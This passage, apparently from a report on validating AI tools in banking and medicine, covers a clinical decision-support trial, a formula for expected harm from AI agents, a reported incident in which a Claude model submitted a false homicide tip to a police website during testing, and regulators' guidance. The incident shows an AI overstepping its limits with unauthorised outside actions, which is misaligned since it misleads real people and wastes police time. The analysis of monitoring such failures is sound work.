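| Treatment, judged from the notes | 13% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool |

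The improvements in the notes were statistically significant, but neither difference in patients' results was. In the earlier study, only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. In the trial, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

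The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one remains possible. If fewer errors in the notes reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7%, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, even before accounting for each clinician seeing many patients. This trial had about 4,700 per group. Agweyu and colleagues point out that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits, that Penda's care was already relatively good, and that newer models would probably do better.

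Graded notes can improve more than care does because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. In the 2025 study, the largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in recording the patient's history and examination. The estimated benefit also depended on the grader. Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, whereas GPT-4.1's grading of the same kind of notes showed 22% fewer. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians on which notes contained errors was only fair, about the same as agreement among the physicians.

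The advice also has to change what the clinician does. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. A grader who read only the alerts would have scored the tool at about 92% without learning how rarely clinicians fully followed its advice.

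Penda had found this problem during the earlier study by monitoring the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the visible alerts made almost no difference. Some alerts arrived too late because the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had moved on. After Penda made the tool faster and coached the clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

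Korom and colleagues also checked whether the colours were related to errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The treatment colour was therefore informative, but errors were still common in green visits. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the colour was unrelated to the error rate.

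Averages can hide individual successes and harms. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician credits the tool with prompting the referral of an infant whom a specialist then diagnosed with a heart defect. One such case, or one seriously harmed patient, would hardly change a failure rate of 2%. The experts judged the advice in 42 of the 1,000 red alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

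A bank could run a similar trial with less effort, because it already records fees, complaints and missed payments. It could randomly assign customers who ask about repaying early to either the assistant or staff, then count how many in each group later paid a fee they had not expected. For advice on refinancing, it could compare the two groups' missed payments a year later.

### Default-style risk measures for agents

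The bank might later let the assistant change payment dates or process repayments as well as answer questions. It would then be an agent, a system that takes actions. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the standard formula for credit losses to such systems. The authors work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. For loans, the expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover and by the amount owed. For an agent, they propose

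expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts. If each step carries a risk h and the agent takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, the probability of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, that is about 0.1% for ten steps and 1% for a hundred. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps, but under this formula it grows slightly more slowly.) Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody puts right:

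severity = size · (1 − P(detected in time) · P(repaired, if detected))

A bank's agent might take a harmful action in 0.1% of sessions, each time costing one customer $1,000. If the bank detects 90% of these cases in time and can repair 80% of those, the severity is $280 per case, and a million sessions cause expected harm of $280,000. If it detects only 20% in time, the expected harm is $840,000, even though the agent takes harmful actions at the same rate.

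A bank can use the formula to decide what to monitor, including how many steps the agent takes unreviewed, how quickly staff notice mistakes and how many accounts the agent can reach. The inputs are much harder to estimate than those for loans. Harmful actions are rarer than loan defaults, which are common enough to count, and attackers change their methods, so last year's rate may not apply this year. Nagaraj and Lee use invented values throughout and call estimation from real deployments the central open problem.

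Multiplying the average probability of a harmful action, the average probability that it goes undetected and its average reach can understate the expected harm, because an attack may raise all three at once. In one simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Agents that use the same language model can also fail together, much as borrowers default together in a recession.

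A bank can hold capital to cover loan losses, but no amount of capital can recover leaked customer data. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and repair cannot keep irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, so the bank has to prevent the action that causes it. Their proof assumes that no review can stop the action before it takes effect. This is realistic for an agent that sends data or messages without approval, but not where a bank holds each outgoing payment until an employee approves it.

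### A false tip to the police

An incident at Anthropic shows how long detection can take. On 18 July 2026, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

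Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to report it. The company was running a test, not serving a customer, so the case is weak evidence of how often deployed models do such things. But the action affected a real police site, and in the terms of Nagaraj and Lee's formula, detection after 81 days comes too late to stop detectives from spending time on a false lead.

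Grading the text might not have helped, because a false tip can read like a true one. Sampling would probably have missed the false tip too, since a reviewer who reads 0.3% of sessions has a 0.3% chance of seeing any particular one. A simple check on actions would have been more reliable. Anderson describes a second incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. A daily list of every form that a model had sent to an outside website would have included both cases, without anyone having to judge the text.

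## What regulators and bank validators accept as evidence

A bank that has tested, audited and monitored its loan assistant still has to convince its own validators, and perhaps a supervisor, that the evidence is good enough. Everyone involved knows roughly what to expect for a model that predicts loan defaults: a calibration check, a backtest and a written challenge to the design. Expectations for the assistant vary by country, and US regulators have so far set hardly any.

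### How the US guidance changed

From 2011, US banks worked from SR 11-7, general guidance on models from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its definition of a model already required quantitative estimates, so a chatbot was never an obvious fit, but supervisors applied the guidance more and more widely.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. Its new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

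That reason concerns the technology, not the output. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that returns a probability of default but not a language model that returns the same probability, even though a validator could check both against the same actual defaults. The loan assistant would be outside the guidance even if it attached a perfectly calibrated confidence to every answer.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion ten days later in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. But she also asked, "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?", a question the agencies had not answered when they narrowed their guidance.

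The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing the risk. According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Stanley (2026) makes this point to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves.

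The Federal Reserve states in SR 26-2 that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, even for the models it covers. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In April the agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this request would come "in the near future", but the agencies did not appear to have published it by early December. They have a separate consultation open until 16 December on how banks manage suppliers in general, described in Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It is relevant to an assistant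 that runs on a supplier's model, but it doesn't settle how to validate the assistant.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. In the framework, "super intelligence" means everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it covers the loan assistant. The term follows a presidential executive order and doesn't refer to machines that are smarter than people.

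The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to testing and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same logic, the loan assistant would deserve more scrutiny once it could change payment dates, even with the same language model behind it.

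Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for validating and monitoring these systems. Under the framework, a bank may adapt how often, how widely and how independently it validates a system, based on the possible consequences of its use, how fast it changes, whether it can give different answers to the same question, and how much it depends on a supplier. Most of these factors are also reasons why a credit backtest doesn't carry over to the assistant. The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

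None of this is required, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. An examiner can use it to ask how a bank would notice a rare failure, but neither the examiner nor the bank can use it to prove that one failure in 10,000 answers is acceptable. Morrison Foerster still thinks banks can use it to learn what examiners may consider, and a cautious bank will probably prepare answers to the questions it raises.

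Examiners began asking banks about AI before the framework existed. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that these questions had become part of routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued the same month that examiners already had usable tools. A US bank may therefore learn from its examiner what counts as adequate evidence before any agency writes it down.

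### Supervisors in Britain and Singapore

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, took the opposite approach. Its statement on model risk, SS1/23, applies to all types of model, including AI. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover models that write text.

| Document | Does it cover generative AI? | What it means for a bank |
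|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | No | The bank's own governance decides the controls |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Yes | Examiners may use it, but it sets no requirements |
| British SS1/23 | Yes, if the tool meets the definition of a model | The supervisor expects the bank to validate and monitor the tool as a model |
| Singapore's guidelines, October 2026 | Yes, by name, along with AI agents | The supervisor expects controls in proportion to the risk |

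Including text in the definition doesn't tell a validator what to compare the text with. The PRA's most detailed comments so far concern machine learning in general. In October 2025 it showed slides to 21 firms, as Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) records. The slides, Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), raise several problems that also apply to a loan assistant:

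- Developers often test models on clean data and then use them in noisy or hostile conditions, so the test results are too optimistic.
- Checking performance every six months may be too seldom for a model that changes.
- Many changes that are each too small to trigger a new validation can add up to a large one. A bank that edits its assistant's instructions every week would have this problem.
- A model can deteriorate too abruptly for repairs, so the bank should consider having an approved fallback and, in extreme cases, a way to switch the model off.

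The PRA also warns against relying on SHAP and LIME, the two methods that gave conflicting results for the loan applications in Pratama and Tseng's audit. Both assume that the inputs are unrelated to one another. When inputs are related, as income and loan size usually are, the methods may rank their influence wrongly. Such a ranking would therefore give a supervisor only weak evidence that a bank understands its model.

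British firms mostly like the supervisor's principles in SS1/23. Bank of England (2026) summarises three discussions from late 2025 with banks and insurers, most of which saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several said their traditional way of validating models could not continue in its present form as generative AI spread. That approach depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they no longer considered feasible for complex AI. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

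Senior model-risk staff at ten banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how their institutions classified, listed, monitored and validated models. Oliver Wyman advises banks on such matters, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its account agrees with the Bank of England's.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has guidelines that cover AI whether or not a system counts as a model. Digital Policy Alert reports that it issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that the draft asked firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The rating determines how strict the testing, monitoring and control of changes should be. Rajah & Tann's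 *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two practical companions from March 2026, a toolkit from the authority and a handbook from the country's banking association on guardrails for generative AI.

An international bank may therefore have to treat the same assistant as a model in London, as an AI system in Singapore, and as neither a model nor a separate category of risk in New York. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, addressed to boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026).

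### What practitioners said at the Turing–FCA workshop

On the day the US agencies published SR 26-2, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, held a workshop with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers. More than 30 senior people attended from the FCA, the Bank of England and firms including Barclays, HSBC, Morgan Stanley and Aviva. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* is one organiser's account of the workshop.

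Goel ran an anonymous live poll and asked people to answer from their own experience where possible. Most of them were directly involved in deploying or governing AI, with slightly more from risk, compliance and technical roles than from others. The main answers were:

| Subject of the question | Leading answer |
|---|---|
| Most underestimated risk | Failures that appear only in live, connected systems |
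| Most informative evidence about an agent's behaviour in use | Stress tests and deliberate attacks, ahead of benchmarks and sandboxes |
| Hard to answer credibly | Whether monitoring will detect harmful failures in time |
| Missing benchmarks | Keeping to policy, staying within limits and referring cases to people, along with rare but severe failures |
| Greatest expected disagreement between firms, regulators and academics | What counts as sufficient evidence |
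| Biggest future regret | Spending too little on AI-assisted evaluation and on monitoring |

The poll didn't offer live testing as an option, so the second answer doesn't show that practitioners trust stress tests more than observation of the deployed system. It also doesn't contradict Breeden's case for relying mainly on monitoring. People at the workshop seem to have agreed that monitoring matters but doubted that it works quickly enough.

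The discussions help explain why participants expected a dispute about evidence. They said teams had too many metrics and dashboards and too little clarity about what result was acceptable. Staff who build or use the systems often didn't know which documents validators wanted. Validators tend to be cautious because they take the blame if something goes wrong.

A product manager may see the loan assistant's 3,000 clean answers as a perfect record, while a validator may see a failure rate that could still be as high as one in 1,000. They can agree on the data and the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the assistant should go live, because they differ on how much harm is tolerable and who should bear the uncertainty.

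Three current and former heads of model risk at very large financial firms also spoke on a panel. They considered chatbots and document search "yesterday's news" and were more worried about agents. They said models had improved so much in 6 to 18 months that validators now spent less time on obvious failures and more on subtle ones. The panel accepted language models as judges of tasks such as summarisation but thought them much less suitable for judging an agent's decisions. It also did not expect people to write or review enough test cases. In one of the breakout groups, some participants questioned human grading as a gold standard, since people agree only when they have detailed rules. They thought a model that follows the same rules might leave a better audit trail. They still wanted some human grading for calibration, and Human-Calibrated Automated Testing uses it for the same purpose.

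The panel said that business teams may find ways around validation if it takes too long. Stricter tests that slow validation could therefore leave a bank with more unvalidated AI.

### What a poll of about 30 people can show

Suppose 30 people answered a question and half chose the same option. If they were a random sample of all practitioners, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The order of the options is also uncertain. If 12 people chose the leading answer and 8 chose the next, the difference of 4 would be smaller than its standard error of √20, or about 4.5.

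The organisers invited the participants, mostly from large firms in Britain, rather than sampling at random, so even this margin is too narrow. Colleagues from the same institution may share its views, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on evaluation probably think evaluation is harder or more important than others do. The poll's options also shaped the result, because they left out three risks that participants named as underestimated: the cost of running large models, dependence on technology and loss of staff skills.

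The poll is better evidence that people who do the work have these worries. It would be hard to argue, for instance, that validators at big banks consider benchmark scores sufficient. The poll doesn't show what share of banks have a given problem, and it doesn't measure disagreement about evidence, because respondents only said where they expected to find disagreement. To measure the disagreement itself, someone could give the same validation file to several validators, examiners and academics, ask each whether the assistant may go live, and calculate Cohen's kappa from their decisions.

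### Keep the framework, replace it or restrict the uses

One of three broad views on what should happen next is to keep model risk management and add to it. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) argues that large US banks must add tests and controls to their existing frameworks, above all for hallucinations and toxic language. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote it before the US agencies excluded generative AI from their guidance, so in the United States the case now rests on good practice instead. A Turing Institute report, summarised in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), also examines how to adapt SR 11-7 and SS1/23 to generative AI.

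The main attraction is that banks already have the people and procedures. They keep lists of their models, rank them by risk, and employ validators with the authority to stop a launch. They can do all of this for a model that doesn't output numbers. An independent reviewer can ask why the assistant answers questions about hardship at all, or what happens when the tariff changes, without calculating anything.

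The approach is weakest in outcomes analysis. A validator may fill in that part of the form with a groundedness score or an AI judge's average mark, making the file look complete even though nobody has compared the assistant's answers with real outcomes. The British firms' complaint about understanding a model's inner workings also applies here, and more strongly when a supplier keeps those workings secret. Participants at the Turing–FCA workshop saw no alternative to testing inputs and outputs in such cases.

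The second view is that generative AI needs its own regime. Bowman's remark about a different approach leaves room for this, and Singapore's guidelines are a partial example, since they cover AI that isn't a model. Some of the risks lie outside model risk management. A leak of customer data through the assistant is a security failure even if every answer was correct, and a general-purpose system can be put to new uses after it is approved. At the workshop, Lukasz Szpruch of the Turing Institute presented one possible basis for such a regime, developed with Sudjianto and two others. It attaches risks and controls to what a system can do, such as sending a payment, so that a bank doesn't have to start over for each use. Participants asked what counts as a capability and how much risk appears only when several capabilities work together.

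A separate regime would also create disputes about which rules apply. If the assistant explained a refusal that came from the default model, the bank would have to apply one set of rules to the score and another to the explanation. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a distinct category of risk, partly because AI failures show up as familiar credit, compliance or operational problems. Detailed rules might also be out of date soon after publication, a concern the agencies themselves have stated about the technology.

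The third option is to allow only uses whose outputs somebody can check. The loan assistant could quote fees from the tariff and list required documents, but it would pass questions about refinancing to an adviser. This option fits the evidence best in one respect, because the methods for measuring error are much stronger where there is a document or a later event to compare the output with. It also limits the damage from a wrong estimate of the error rate. A panellist at the workshop warned that in some uses, even 5% errors can be huge.

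But a reply that is easy to check can still be unsafe, for example if it states the correct fee and omits that the fee lapses next month. The restriction would also remove much of what customers might find useful, including advice at night when no adviser is available. And banks don't hold human advisers to this standard, since they seldom learn whether an adviser's recommendation to refinance was right. Breeden suggests comparing the assistant with staff in the same job, which would at least apply one standard to both. Some workshop participants described a milder version, in which a bank starts with tight restrictions and relaxes them as its confidence grows. That only works if the bank decides beforehand which results would justify each step, because otherwise it will relax the restrictions in response to business pressure.

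A bank could combine these three views by keeping independent validators and a list of models from the old framework, adding security controls for agents, and releasing only the answers it can check while it collects evidence on the rest. None of the three provides a maximum acceptable error rate for advice, so somebody at the bank has to choose one, as clinicians chose 10% for ovarian surgery, and defend it.

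### Reporting rules for language models in medicine

Medical researchers have written more precise guidelines than banks have for what a study of a language model should disclose. TRIPOD is a family of checklists for studies of clinical prediction models. Under the 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, researchers should define the predictors and the outcome, explain the sample size, and state how they measured performance, for example through ranking and calibration.

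Gallifant and colleagues adapted it to language models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025). The checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the others depend on the task and the type of research. Compared with the rules for risk models, the emphasis shifts as follows:

| | Risk model | Language model that writes text |
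|---|---|---|
| Input | Defined predictors, such as age or tumour size | Prompts and how the researchers developed them |
| Model | How the model calculates a risk | Name, version, training date and settings such as temperature |
| Performance | Ranking and calibration | Accuracy, relevance, consistency and types of error |
| Judgement | Who assessed the outcome, if that took interpretation | Assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement with one another |

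There is no longer a fixed list of predictors, because a prompt can contain anything. Calibration no longer suits every study, but if the model produces probabilities, researchers should explain how they obtained them. TRIPOD-LLM instead emphasizes how well an automatic measure of text quality agrees with human evaluation for the intended use.

MI-CLAIM-GEN, by Miao and colleagues, revises a 2020 checklist for clinical AI. Generative models can perform a task with few or no training examples, and their outputs are open-ended, so the new version changes what authors report about training, evaluation, interpretability and reproducibility. Miao and colleagues also ask authors to explain more clearly how they selected patients from unstructured records. Even when a model needs no training examples, researchers need separate test data, because they adjust their prompts until the answers look right.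 Any cases they used for that have to stay out of the test, just as a bank can't backtest a default model on the loans used to fit it.

Both are rules for reporting, not for approval, so a study could satisfy every item and still show that the model is dangerous. They are useful to a bank because they list what another person needs to repeat an evaluation: the exact model, the prompts, the settings, the dates and the instructions to the graders. The bank would also have to save the answers, because once a supplier withdraws a model, an auditor with a complete file can regrade the old answers but can't generate new ones.
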